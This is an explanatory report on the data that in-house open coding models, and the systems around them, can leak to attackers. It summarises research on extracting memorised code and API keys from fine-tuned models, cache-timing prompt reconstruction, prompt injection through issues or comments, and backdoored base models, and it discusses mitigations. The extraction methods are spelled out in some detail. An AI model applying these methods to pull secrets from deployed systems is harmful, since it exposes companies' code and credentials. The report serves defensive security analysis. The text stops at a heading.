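# What in-house open-source language models in software teams reveal to an attacker

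## What an in-house language model knows about a company

A company runs an in-house language model on its own machines instead of sending requests over the internet to a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Software teams use these models to complete, explain and review code, and increasingly to write it. The models are usually open, meaning that anyone can download and run their weights (the billions of numbers that training produces). People often call open models open-source, although their developers may keep the training data and code closed.

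A freshly downloaded model contains nothing private about the company. To make it useful for the company's own software, the team gives it code, documents and access to tools. The systems around the model then hold copies of that material and credentials for those tools, which are what an attacker is after.

### Why teams run models in-house

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) compares two 28-day periods in which one developer at Pegatron, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, worked on the same production code. In the first, the developer used Claude Code, a proprietary coding agent (a program that uses a language model to read files, run commands and change code on its own), with Claude models on Anthropic's servers. Source code, database schemas and logs therefore left the company. In the second, the developer used OpenCode, an open-source agent,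 with GLM, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on Pegatron's own hardware, and the traffic between agent and model stayed on the company network. The in-house arrangement cost 40.1% less in total when other projects shared the hardware, and 43.8% more when only this project used it. Fixes made up 74.9% of the developer's commits with the in-house arrangement, against 45.9% with Claude. The study covers only one developer, which is too few to generalise from.

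Developers elsewhere give similar reasons. Cost and privacy came first in a 2026 survey that Mozilla reported on, and buyers also considered licence terms (31%) and ownership (26%). In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative adds the wish to audit and modify the software they run. Legal restrictions can also be a reason. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical workloads.

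The number of software teams that do this is harder to establish. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* draws on the same survey, which reached 1,494 developers who were adding AI functions to their applications. Of these, 79% used open models and 71% closed ones, but only 51% of the open-model users ran them in production. However, building AI into a product differs from using a model on the team's own repositories. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), which covers more than 15,000 professional developers, is more relevant. Between May and July 2026, 90% of them used coding agents at work at least weekly. Claude Code led with 39% and OpenCode had 7%, though some OpenCode users will have connected it to a hosted model. Open models are common, but probably only a minority of teams, of unknown size, use in-house coding assistants built on them.

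When a team hosts its own model, the outside provider no longer receives the code, so a breach at the provider cannot expose it. But self-hosting keeps only the traffic to the model inside the company. An agent's tools can still fetch packages, open web pages or push files to a public repository. A model run through Ollama, a widely used inference server (a program that loads a model and answers requests to it), is also not necessarily local. Ollama has offered models on its own cloud since September 2025, and its *Cloud models* (2025) explains that developers list and run these with the same commands as local ones. Ollama states that it does not store or log what it processes there. Administrators can switch the cloud features off, but a team that self-hosts for confidentiality has to know that this option exists.

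*Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS's study of exposed Ollama servers, contrasts them with hosted services, which come with central monitoring, access controls and abuse prevention. A self-hosted server has these only if the company sets them up.

### Where the company's information sits

The downloaded base model contains public material, which may include traces of any code the company has published. It contains none of the company's private code, and this remains true however long the company uses it, because answering questions does not change the weights.

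Fine-tuning does change them. It is further training on a smaller dataset, here the company's own code and documents. Teams do it because general models perform poorly on code they have never seen. In *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026), Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM customised models to two private repositories and found that moderately sized customised models could do significantly better than much larger uncustomised ones. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a version of Gemini, Google's proprietary model, trained on internal engineering data. It beat the ordinary Gemini in a blind test with over 29,000 Google developers.

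A model's weights can hold much of a codebase's structure. In *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Yanuganti, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a model generate thousands of questions about a repository, each paired with the files a developer would need to read to answer it. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer such questions with only file paths and without a search index. On questions held back from training, it gave exactly the right set of files 92% of the time for Click, 89% for Flask and 78% for Jinja, three Python projects with fewer than 100 code files each. For PyTorch, which has about 3,940 Python files, recall (a looser measure of whether the model finds relevant files) was 59%. These scores probably overstate how well the method works, because the projects are public and well known, so the base model may already have been trained on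 them, and the test questions came from the same generator as the training questions. Still, for small projects, the researchers largely achieved their aim of turning the weights into "a compact, parametric index of the repository". Whether a fine-tuned model also repeats code word for word (memorisation) is a separate question.

Information in a model's weights stays there until the company retrains the model without it and deletes the old files. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a large technology company that trained its own 92-billion-parameter coding model for more than 100,000 internal developers. The company fully retrains the model in scheduled cycles because each run needs so much computing power. A service name that a developer deletes from the code today may therefore remain in such a model until the next cycle.

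The inference server handles every request along with its context, which is everything the model receives at that moment, including the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), files, earlier messages and tool results. In the Pegatron deployment, the average context was roughly 73,000 tokens, or word fragments. To save work, the inference server vLLM keeps the intermediate numbers that the model computes from a prompt and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. At Pegatron, this cache supplied 86.4% of all prompt tokens. According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the server discards the least recently used entries first, and only when new requests need the space. Entries could therefore remain in the cache for a long time on a quiet server.

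Users cannot read the cache directly, but they can infer what it contains from response times, because a prompt gets a faster answer if its beginning is already cached. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on coding agents, cites PromptPeek, an attack that exploited shared caches in vLLM and a similar server to reconstruct other users' prompts token by token. As a remedy, vLLM offers an optional salt, a value that restricts cache reuse to requests carrying the same salt.

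Many teams add retrieval, which means searching the company's files for relevant passages and putting them into the model's context. The search runs on an index that usually holds copies of passages from repositories, wikis and tickets. A deleted document can still turn up in answers until the team updates the index. An index can also mix files with different access permissions. A check at search time can enforce those permissions, but Jha and colleagues point out that no such check can withhold what fine-tuning has already put into shared weights.

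The coding assistant or agent assembles the context and shows the answer. A context lasts for one request, but the agent normally saves the conversation so that the developer can resume it. OpenCode writes sessions and message history to a local database, while Claude Code keeps transcripts as files. Some agents also keep notes, called memory, that they reuse in later sessions. A password that appears in any of these records stays on the disk until someone deletes the record.

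Tools hold less text but give access to more systems. An agent uses them to run shell commands, query databases or read the issue tracker, and it needs credentials that work until they expire or somebody revokes them. Pegatron's developer ran every OpenCode session with full tool access. The same agent software can also run with different models. Ollama, for example, documents how to run Claude Code with a local open model. So when a flaw is in the agent software, an incident with a proprietary model can be good evidence about in-house deployments too.

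Request logs are the last source of information and are easy to overlook. vLLM does not log requests by default, according to Red Hat's documentation, but an administrator can turn logging on. Adobe warns customers who connect its software to Ollama that request logs can include prompts, and advises them to enable logging only while troubleshooting. Logged prompts remain for as long as the company keeps its logs, so any source code in them may be kept longer than anyone intended.

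### Secrets and architecture

Attackers can get two kinds of information from all this. The first is secrets, which are passwords, API keys, tokens and other strings that grant access. Anyone with a valid secret can do damage at once, without understanding anything else about the company. But as soon as the company knows of the leak, it can revoke the secret and issue a new one.

Architectural knowledge covers how the company's systems fit together, including service names, hostnames, library versions, the steps of a login, and known defects that the team has not yet fixed. These details don't grant access on their own, but they help an intruder decide what to attack next. The intruder can look up published vulnerabilities for a library version, or use the login steps to work out which service issues the tokens that the others accept. The company cannot revoke this information, and changing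 the architecture takes months, so a leaked description stays accurate for a long time. The company may not notice the leak, because new employees also ask how login works.

The file-finding model of Yanuganti and colleagues was trained on questions such as which files handle a web request from its arrival to the finished page. An intruder doing reconnaissance would ask for the same files as a developer fixing a bug.

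### Five positions an attacker can hold

Jha and colleagues sort attackers by capability into five classes, one of which is the compromised agent itself. For leaks, sorting them by the position of the person behind the attack is more useful, since an agent usually acts against its user because someone else has manipulated it.

An outsider may be able to reach the server over the network. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to others, and many operators have done so. The outsider can then send requests and read the answers without seeing the weights, which is called black-box access. SentinelLABS notes that if retrieval is connected, the outsider can ask for the project roadmap or any API keys in the code instead of breaking into a file server. Over 48% of the exposed hosts in its study advertised that their models could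 call tools, but this does not prove that anyone had connected company systems to them.

An attacker with a stolen employee account also has black-box access to the model, plus access to whatever that employee may open. What the attacker can learn from the assistant depends largely on whether it is limited to the employee's permissions or answers from a wider index.

An attacker who can write text that the assistant will read does not need an account. The attacker hides instructions in an issue, a code comment or a web page, a technique called prompt injection. If the model follows the instructions, it acts with the permissions of the developer who asked for help. The attacker cannot see the result directly, so they need a channel to send it out, such as a web request.

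A supplier that publishes a base model, or an altered copy of a popular one, can plant a backdoor in it before the company downloads it. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Planting it doesn't disclose any of the company's information, so the supplier must still get information back, for example by querying the model after the company has fine-tuned it.

Finally, an attacker may never touch the deployment but come across a transcript, a log, a screenshot or a set of fine-tuned weights that an employee or an agent has uploaded somewhere public. An attacker who finds the weights can query the model without limit, on a machine the company can't monitor.

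### What an intruder with the repository already has

Much of what an assistant could disclose is already in the repository in plain text. An intruder who has copied the repository can read the configuration files, dependency lists and login code directly, and can run their own open model over the copy. A leak through the company's model matters to the extent that it reveals more than the intruder could learn this way.

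The company's model can give an intruder access to more material. It may draw on another team's repository, on tickets and design documents, or on material that is gone from the current files but survives in weights or old transcripts. Deleted code is often available without the model, since a full copy of a repository normally includes its history. The model saves less time than people tend to assume, because intruders can search copied code with a model of their own. Either model can easily find code that keyword search misses because the names differ, as in Yanuganti and colleagues' example of a search for a "delete user function" that misses one named "remove account". The company's model saves time mainly when the intruder cannot copy the code, or when copying it would set off an alarm.

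The risk from aggregation is harder to judge. A hostname in one file, a library version in another and an open defect in the issue tracker may each look harmless, but an assistant with access to all three can combine them in one answer. An intruder with access only to the repository would not have the defect report.

How much an attacker learns from the assistant depends on what access they already have. An outsider with no other access learns something from every true answer about the company's systems. Someone who has stolen a senior developer's account can copy most of the code in an afternoon, and learns little more from the assistant unless it draws on files that the developer couldn't open.

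## How much private code a fine-tuned model repeats: the StarCoder2 experiments

A company's code may not be recoverable from a model fine-tuned on it. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of open coding models, and measured how often the models reproduced the training code word for word. StarCoder2's developers had published its training data, so the researchers could pick code that the base model had probably not seen.

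### What counts as extractable

Salerno and colleagues use a definition of extractability that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues proposed for language models in general. The definition divides a passage from the training data into a prefix, which is the first k tokens, and a suffix, which is the rest. The suffix is extractable with k tokens of context if the model, given only the prefix, produces exactly that suffix under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so the result doesn't depend on random sampling.

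The researchers frame this as a game between a challenger and an attacker. The challenger trains a model on a dataset, picks a passage from it and gives the attacker the passage's prefix. The attacker, who has only black-box access to the model, submits a guess at the suffix and wins if it matches.

A real attacker has a harder job, because they need the text that comes just before the part they want and must judge for themselves whether the model's output is genuine. A prefix of 100 tokens is roughly ten lines of Java, which an attacker might get from a single leaked file or from a public client library that shares code with a private server.

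### How the experiment worked

The StarCoder2 models had 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, or weights (3B, 7B and 15B). As a stand-in for private code, the researchers used 20,000 Java files from public GitHub repositories with strong copyleft licences, because StarCoder2's developers had left such code out of its training data. The files came from a collection whose makers had also removed near-copies of StarCoder2's training data.

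Each model trained on the files for three epochs (full passes through the data). After each epoch, the researchers checked the validation loss, which is the model's error on held-back files. It never rose, so by the usual test the models were not overfitting. A team that watched only validation loss would have had no warning that the models were repeating private code.

For the attack, the researchers took 300-token spans from the training files. The last 50 tokens of each span were the suffix, and the 100 to 250 tokens before it were the prefix. They grouped the spans by how often each occurred in the training files and drew 1,000 from each group. An answer counted only if it matched all 50 tokens of the suffix. Even one renamed variable made it a failure, so the results are a lower bound on what the models had retained.

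In the same test, the 3B model could complete 26.3% of the most duplicated spans before any fine-tuning, and the 15B model 30.0%. Many of these were standard licence texts, and Java's rigid syntax makes some other code easy to guess. *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck* (2025) similarly reports that a base model had largely memorised two other code datasets before being fine-tuned on them. An attacker learns nothing about the company from text that the base model can already produce, so that text has to be subtracted from the fine-tuned model's total.

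### Copies, context and epochs

The number of copies made the largest difference. The table shows the share of spans that each model reproduced after three epochs, given a 100-token prefix. Figures in brackets are percentage-point gains over the base model.

| Occurrences in the training files | 3B | 7B | 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 4.9% (+2.5) | 6.1% (+4.2) | 7.5% (+5.2) |
| Twice | 23.7% (+17.2) | 23.8% (+18.1) | 35.2% (+27.7) |
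| Three times | 45.1% (+32.9) | 45.0% (+34.8) | 54.4% (+41.7) |
| More than three times | 63.1% (+36.8) | 57.8% (+32.9) | 60.9% (+30.9) |

A single extra copy of the code raises the share of spans that the 3B model repeats from about one in twenty to almost one in four. This matters for companies because their code contains many copies. Teams start a new service by copying an old one, along with its connection settings, logging and error handling, so the most duplicated text often describes how services connect to each other.

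A longer prefix also helps the attacker. For the most duplicated spans, lengthening the prefix from 100 to 250 tokens raised the 3B model's rate from 63.1% to 81.5% and the 15B model's from about 61% to 88.8%. Part of the increase comes from easier guessing, since the base models also did better with more context. But the gain over the base model grew too, from 37 to 50 percentage points for the 3B model and from 31 to 47 for the 15B model.

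More epochs also led to more repetition. On the most duplicated spans, the 3B model's repetition rate was 45.9% after one epoch, 59.5% after two and 63.1% after three. The 15B model's rate was 54.9% after the first epoch and rose six points over the next two.

### Do smaller models leak more?

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking fine-tuning data, and they advise companies to prefer larger ones. Their figures support this only for spans that occur more than three times, where the 3B model gained 36.8 points and the 15B model 30.9. In every other group, the 15B model gained more. The difference for unique spans is small enough that chance may explain some of it, but for spans that occur two or three times, the 15B model gained about ten points more.

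Even for the most duplicated spans, the pattern appears only from the second epoch onward. After one epoch, the 15B model had gained 24.9 points and the 3B model 19.6.

The claim is based on text with many copies, which matters least to a company because it includes a lot of boilerplate. Code that appears once or twice is more likely to be specific to the business. A company that switched to a larger model on this advice could leak more of this code.

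### Which kinds of text come out

Two of the researchers manually sorted 917 of the spans that occurred three times. The fine-tuned 15B model reproduced 69% of the licence texts, 55% of the data carriers (dictionaries and similar structures that hold values), 47% of the documentation and 39% of the code logic. Only two spans were test code, too few to draw any conclusion.

Licences were the most common type of span the fine-tuned model completed, but mostly because the base model could already complete them. The 3B base model completed 120 of the 917 spans, 107 of which were licences. After fine-tuning, it completed 400, of which 185 were licences. Fine-tuning therefore produced a net gain of 280 completed spans, 202 of which were not licences.

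These kinds of text differ a lot in value to an attacker who wants to know how a company's systems fit together. A licence header may name the company or a third-party component, but it reveals little else. Documentation is more useful, since comments explain what a service does, what its callers must send and sometimes why a workaround exists. Data carriers are probably the most useful per line, because in a company's code they can hold hostnames, error codes or lists of each role's permissions. Code logic can reveal the order of the checks in a login, but 50 tokens is only about five lines. An attacker could use those lines as a new prefix to get more, although one wrong token would spoil everything after it.

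The researchers also found names, email addresses and GitHub links in the memorised text. Passwords and keys behave differently enough to require separate experiments.

### Telling real code from invented code

In the game, the challenger checks the answer, but a real attacker has no challenger to do this. An attacker who tries unique spans on the 3B model gets about nineteen wrong completions for every right one, and the wrong ones may look just as plausible. Li, Wang and colleagues try to narrow down the candidates by comparing the fine-tuned model with a base model in *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025).

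The researchers study models fine-tuned on pairs of instructions and responses, such as a description of a program and the program itself. The attacker knows all or part of either the instruction or the response and wants the other. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a general dataset and sent it 10,000 queries, no answer matched the training data exactly. The model had still retained much of the data, since it predicted the next token correctly 83% of the time when given the correct preceding text. Direct queries worked poorly because one early wrong token changed the rest of the answer, which the researchers call branch deviation.

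Their method, differentiated data extraction, looks for those wrong turns:

1. The attacker queries the fine-tuned model and records how probable each token in its answer was. Any token below a threshold, set at 80%, marks a place where the answer may have gone wrong.
2. At up to ten of these places, the attacker makes the model take its second choice instead and continue from there. The base model also produces continuations from the same places.
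3. The attacker keeps two of the fine-tuned model's answers. One is the answer closest to the base model's output, in case the model learned the example only weakly. The other is the answer that differs most from the fine-tuned model's other answers, in case it learned the example very well.

The code experiment used CodeLlama-7B, fine-tuned on 3,000 instruction-response pairs from OSS-Instruct, a public dataset. When the attacker knew the full instruction, 79.5% of the recovered responses contained a run of at least 25 tokens identical to the original, compared with 77.4% for repeated direct queries. When the attacker knew only a quarter of the instruction's words, the figures were 58.8% and 55.3%. For recovering instructions from code, they were only 22.3% and 16.8%.

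These rates are high, but they are only a few points above the base model's. They also can't be compared directly with Salerno and colleagues' gains, because they include matching code that CodeLlama would have written from the same instruction without fine-tuning. For example, there are only so many ways to write a stopwatch class from a detailed description.

The method also requires some knowledge of the training examples and a server that returns token probabilities, and an attacker may lack one or both. Li and colleagues checked 14 commercial model services and found that eight returned these probabilities in practice. For an in-house model, the company decides whether to return them when it sets up the inference server.

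Their proposed defence raises the probability that the server reports for the top choice at each token to a random value above the attacker's threshold, so that no token looks uncertain. Greedy answers stay the same, and in most other settings CodeLlama's score on a standard coding test changed by no more than 3%. But the defence assumes that the company knows the threshold. Li and colleagues also concede that an attacker could estimate the true probabilities by repeatedly requesting one token at a time, though this would take far more requests. The defence also does nothing against direct queries, which recovered nearly as much code.

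### Why a public base model helps the attacker

If a company fine-tunes an open model, the attacker can download the same base model and give both models the same prefix, as Salerno and colleagues did to correct their results. A completion that both models produce is probably generic, but one that only the fine-tuned model produces is more likely to come from the company's files, though the model may still have invented it in the company's style.

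The attacker may not need the right base model. Li and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on a mathematics model built on Llama 2, using Gemma and ChatGLM3 instead of Llama 2 for the comparison. The results were almost as good as with Llama 2. Hiding the base model's name is therefore weak protection, at least against this method.

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can also reveal what the training data was about, without recovering any of it. In *Diff Mining* (2026), Kocher, West and colleagues run both models over ordinary web text. At each position, they subtract the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score, then count which tokens fine-tuning raises most often. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking gives extra weight to "cake" even in unrelated text.

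They designed the method for auditors, and one of their tests used a Llama 3.3 model that other researchers had trained on 52 false claims and then trained to conceal them. The most boosted tokens pointed to at least a third of the claims and included the names of programming languages such as Kotlin and Scala. For a company's model, such a list might show which frameworks and products the company's code deals with. The method needs scores for every token in the vocabulary, so it is better suited to someone who has obtained the weights than to someone with an ordinary user account.

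Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) get similar information from the models' internal activity in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. An attacker would certainly need the weights to do this. According to Kocher and colleagues, the approach works less well when the training data also contains unrelated text.

An attacker who knows the topic can use it in place of the prefix. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, mainly study attackers who tamper with the training data, but they first measured what leaks without tampering. They fine-tuned models on about 5,000 examples for three epochs, then prompted them for questions on some 400 mathematics and coding topics, averaging 100 attempts per topic. This recovered, almost word for word, 2.4% of the training questions from Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on a mathematics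 dataset and 1.9% from Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on a mixed one. The rates are low, but the attacker needed only a list of topics and many queries. A supplier who has planted a backdoor in the base model can recover more.

### How far this applies to the models of 2026

StarCoder2 dates from 2024 and CodeLlama from 2023. The open models that companies run now are much more capable, and many are larger. None of these experiments fine-tuned a 2026 model on a company's private code, so their percentages do not carry over to current models. The causes of the repetition probably still apply, because they also show up in newer models.

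The best recent evidence comes from Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They compared versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7B and 32B sizes, from before and after a late stage of its original training. The comparison serves the same purpose as Salerno and colleagues' baseline. Each model received a function's opening line and up to 250 tokens of the code around it. Across all the models and languages tested, the later version reproduced between 0.3% and 1.0% of functions nearly word for word where the earlier version did not.

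These rates are far below those for StarCoder2's duplicated spans, but the task was harder. Each function had 10 to 50 lines, and the researchers kept only functions with logic that an owner might want to protect, which removed most boilerplate. The training data was also vastly larger than any company's repository. The 32B model memorised more than the 7B model. This fits StarCoder2's results for spans with few copies and is another reason to doubt that larger models are safer.

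Meeus and colleagues also looked for leaks that word-for-word tests miss. A coding agent ran each original function and the model's version on the same inputs and compared their behaviour. For between 1.0% and 3.4% of functions, depending on the language, the 32B model wrote code that was worded differently but behaved nearly the same, and it did so only after training on those functions. In one case, the model reproduced values that the original author had hard-coded for particular cities, inside a completely restructured function. Some of these cases may reflect better coding skills instead of memory, since the later version had also trained on other material. But an attacker who wants to know how a login works doesn't need the original variable names, so exact matching underestimates leaks of architecture in particular.

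### What reduces the repetition

Salerno and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before training, which takes little effort. This would probably help less than the table's drop from 63.1% to 4.9% implies, because the spans in the two groups are different kinds of text. The base models' scores show that frequently copied text is easier to predict even before fine-tuning. Salerno and colleagues did not train a model on deduplicated files, so their results don't show how much removing duplicates would help.

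Removing exact copies leaves variants behind. Meeus and colleagues found that functions the model reproduced in different wording had an average of 83 reworded near-equivalents in the training data, against 14 for functions it did not reproduce. They therefore suggest removing code that does the same thing as well as code that looks the same. A company with five slightly different login modules would then have to choose one to train on, and the assistant might be less accurate about the other four.

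Training for fewer epochs helps small models most. If the researchers had stopped after one epoch, the 3B model would have had about half its gain on the most duplicated spans, while the 15B model would have had four fifths of its gain. Whether one epoch is enough to make a model useful depends on the task.

Many teams use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The evidence is mixed on whether it prevents leaks. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, found almost no copying after LoRA, even when each training example appeared 20 times. After full fine-tuning with the same duplication, more than half of the outputs paraphrased training text. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six coding models with LoRA on deduplicated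 Python code, and the models still reproduced some of it.

The studies used different attacks, which explains much of the difference in their results. Wang and Li had the model generate text from an empty prompt and checked whether any of it matched the training text. Catal and colleagues gave it 50 tokens of real code and asked for the next 50, as an attacker with part of a file would. LoRA may well protect against attackers who have no code to start from, but a company should not count on it against someone who already has a fragment.

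Catal and colleagues also tested differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can change the weights and adds random noise. Even the weakest setting cut repetition of licences by about 70% and nearly eliminated repetition of import statements. It cut repetition of control flow (conditions and loops) by only about 20%. Scores on two coding tests did not fall significantly. The privacy guarantee covers single snippets, so it is weaker for a passage that recurs across many files.

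Further training on other material makes older text harder to extract, but does not remove it. With a 250-token prefix, Salerno and colleagues could extract 54.9% of StarCoder2-15B's original training spans before fine-tuning and 23.5% after. In the 3B model, with a shorter prefix, 19% of data carriers remained extractable, compared with 6% of licences. An old service's hostnames may therefore remain in a model's weights after a team stops training on that service's code.

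Salerno and colleagues also advise companies to monitor outputs for memorised text. This is awkward for an in-house assistant because it is meant to show developers the company's own code, so a filter would have to check which files each user may read. Before choosing among these measures, a team can plant made-up secrets, called canaries, in the training data and see how many the model repeats.

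## Passwords and keys: which ones a code model memorises

An attacker can use a key only if the model reproduces every character correctly, whereas a comment with two wrong words still shows what a service does. Services generate keys at random so that nobody can predict them, and most are hard for a model to memorise. Models reproduce a minority easily, though, and a company can't identify those keys by how random they look.

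### Why a random-looking key can be easy to learn

A language model's tokeniser cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly merges characters that often occur side by side. A common sequence such as "json" becomes one token, while an unusual sequence stays in small pieces.

Security tools often assess a string by its character-level entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each distinct character's share of the string. Token-level entropy applies the same formula to tokens.

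The invented string HTMLjsonGridBack has 16 different characters (capitals count separately), so each has a share of 1/16 and the character-level entropy is log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the maximum for that length. If the tokeniser cuts the string into HTML, json, Grid and Back, each token has a share of 1/4 and the token-level entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The same characters in another order, kTjGaLdnHcrMiBos, still have a character-level entropy of 4 bits. If no neighbouring characters form a token, this string has 16 tokens and its token-level entropy is also 4 bits. The fragments in a real key are less obvious than "json", but its token-level entropy can also be lower than its character-level entropy.

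In a 2026 paper on tokenisation (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics), Chen and colleagues report that secrets with high character-level entropy but low token-level entropy are among the easiest for code models to memorise. Their finding builds on a proposed "Entropy-Memorization Law". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language-model theory, summarises this law as a linear correlation in which models memorise lower-entropy data more easily.

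Low entropy is probably only part of the explanation. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) describes controlled tests with random strings of 1,024 tokens. Models guessed low-entropy strings better at first but memorised them more slowly than high-entropy ones. Those strings were much longer than a key and used an alphabet of at most 26 letters, so they may be a poor guide to keys. It may also matter that a key's fragments appear many times in the ordinary code the model was trained on.

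Model families use different tokenisers, so a key that is easy for one model to memorise may be hard for another. A key generator that guarantees high character-level entropy protects against guessing, but it does not ensure that a model won't memorise the key.

### Keys compared with passwords, usernames and addresses

In *Understanding Privacy Risks in Code Models Through Training Dynamics*, Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuned models learn six types of sensitive data. They collected 9,000 Java files, 1,500 for each type, from The Stack v2, a large collection of public code. They used LoRA to fine-tune six open models on 7,200 of the files for ten epochs. After each epoch, they recorded the probability each model gave to the correct tokens of each sensitive value.

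For at least 66% of keys, the average probability stayed below 0.1 throughout training, the worst result for any type. But about 13% of keys and IP addresses averaged above 0.8. Every key had passed a check for character-level entropy before it entered the dataset, so that check did not screen out the keys that were easy to memorise.

The researchers then removed each value from its file, together with 50 neighbouring tokens, and asked the model to fill the gap. The table shows how often the answer contained the missing value, out of 1,200 attempts per type, for three of the six models.

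| Type of data | Stable Code 3B | CodeLlama 13B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | 14.2% | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Username | 12.9% | 3.8% | 10.6% |
| Personal name | 4.7% | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| Email address | 3.5% | 2.2% | 10.3% |
| Password | 7.5% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Key | 6.2% | 0.4% | 3.3% |

Keys and passwords leaked less often than IP addresses in all six models. Usernames leaked more often than IP addresses in five of the six, although Yang and colleagues single out IP addresses as the type most at risk. IP addresses and usernames are both part of the knowledge about a company's architecture that the company cannot revoke.

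The keys that leaked were mostly easy ones. After adjusting for features of the surrounding code, the researchers estimated that the attack's success rate was 45 percentage points lower on hard keys than on easy ones in Stable Code, and 15 points lower in Qwen2.5-Coder 7B.

These rates do not transfer directly to a company's model. The researchers chose The Stack v2 because code models train on it, so the base models may already have memorised some of the values. The researchers did not subtract these from their counts. Ten epochs is also a lot of training. But the researchers tested only publicly routable IP addresses, not the internal ones that fill a company's configuration files.

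### Telling a real key from an invented one

A model asked for a key will usually write something that looks like one, so the attacker has to work out which answers are real, as with other code.

In *How Bad Can It Git?*, the first large study of keys that developers had published by accident, Meli, McNiece and Reaves scanned public GitHub commits for nearly six months. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me*, took files containing 18 types of credential from GitHub, removed the credentials and had six code completion tools fill them in. Two of the credentials the tools produced still worked. Nie, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Secret Memorization in Code LLMs Through Token-Level Characterization*, extracted 1,076 real secrets from five open models, compared with 230 using the method of Huang and colleagues. Much of the improvement came from a standard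 search that follows several candidate answers at once, which found 845 by itself.

Nie and colleagues also compared 311 real keys with 311 invented ones, all generated by StarCoder2-15B. In real keys, the token probabilities were typically lower for the first few tokens and then close to 1 for the rest, while in invented keys they stayed scattered to the end. Real keys also tended to consist of tokens with several characters, while invented ones often used single characters. These results fit the finding on token-level entropy, although the comparison did not include real keys that the model had not memorised.

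An attacker needs token probabilities to use these differences directly, but an in-house server may not return them. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses only the text a model generates. They collected 500 keys, 100 each for OpenAI, OpenRouter, Google, DeepSeek and Stripe, and paired them with code that calls those services. They fine-tuned three open models on this data with LoRA.

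The attack has two stages. The attacker first prompts the model with variants of the standard code for calling a service, keeps the answers formatted like keys, and trains a local model to imitate them. The attacker then draws many more candidates from the local model, whose probabilities are visible, and filters out those that are probably invented. The filter works because invented keys often become repetitive, whereas real ones vary along their whole length. A limit on requests to the company's server would hinder only the first stage.

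| Fine-tuned model | Keys recovered per 100, best earlier method | Keys recovered per 100, new method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 28.0 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.2 | 49.4 |

The earlier figures are more worrying than the gain. For all three models, asking for the most likely continuation did as well as any earlier method, so an attacker with no special technique would have recovered 28 to 44 of every 100 keys. These rates are much higher than those Yang and colleagues reported. One likely reason is that the attacker's code stayed close to the training code, whereas Yang's team cut out the text around each value. Companies that call a service through its standard sample code give an attacker a similar starting point.

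The share of keys recovered also varied a lot between providers and models. Direct queries recovered 3 of 100 Stripe test keys from DeepSeek-Coder but 56 from Llama-3. Different tokenisers might explain part of this, but Zhao and colleagues did not test that.

Even with the new method, most candidate keys were false. About one in four plausible Google keys was real, compared with about one in forty plausible OpenAI keys. The repetition filter helped little. In one test it raised the share of real keys from 6.2% to 6.9%, and the number of real keys recovered was 170 with or without it.

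Zhao and colleagues then gave three deployed systems the same piece of code. Alibaba's Qwen3-27B returned two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, OpenAI's GPT-Codex 5.3 returned one DeepSeek key, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 returned two. The OpenAI and Anthropic models are proprietary. The researchers attribute the leaks to the models' training, which settings in the surrounding software cannot change. They found a public copy of every key on GitHub but, for ethical reasons, did not check whether any still worked. These examples do not show how often such leaks occur.

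Ge, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used GitHub to confirm what models had memorised. In *Probing Privacy Leaks in LLM-based Code Generation via Test Generation*, they had five commercial models write test cases that needed personal data or credentials. They used another language model to discard implausible values, searched GitHub for the rest, and had two people examine the matches. This confirmed an average of 92.6 leaked items. They did not count values without a public match, though some may have been real.

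An attacker who extracts what look like a company's private keys can't check them against public copies, because none should exist. The surest check is to try each candidate at the service it belongs to, which for OpenAI keys would mean dozens of failed logins for each success. Services that log failed attempts can therefore detect this kind of attack. Canaries, which are fake keys planted in the training data, can also reveal it if trying to use them raises an alarm.

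### Keys that appear without anyone asking

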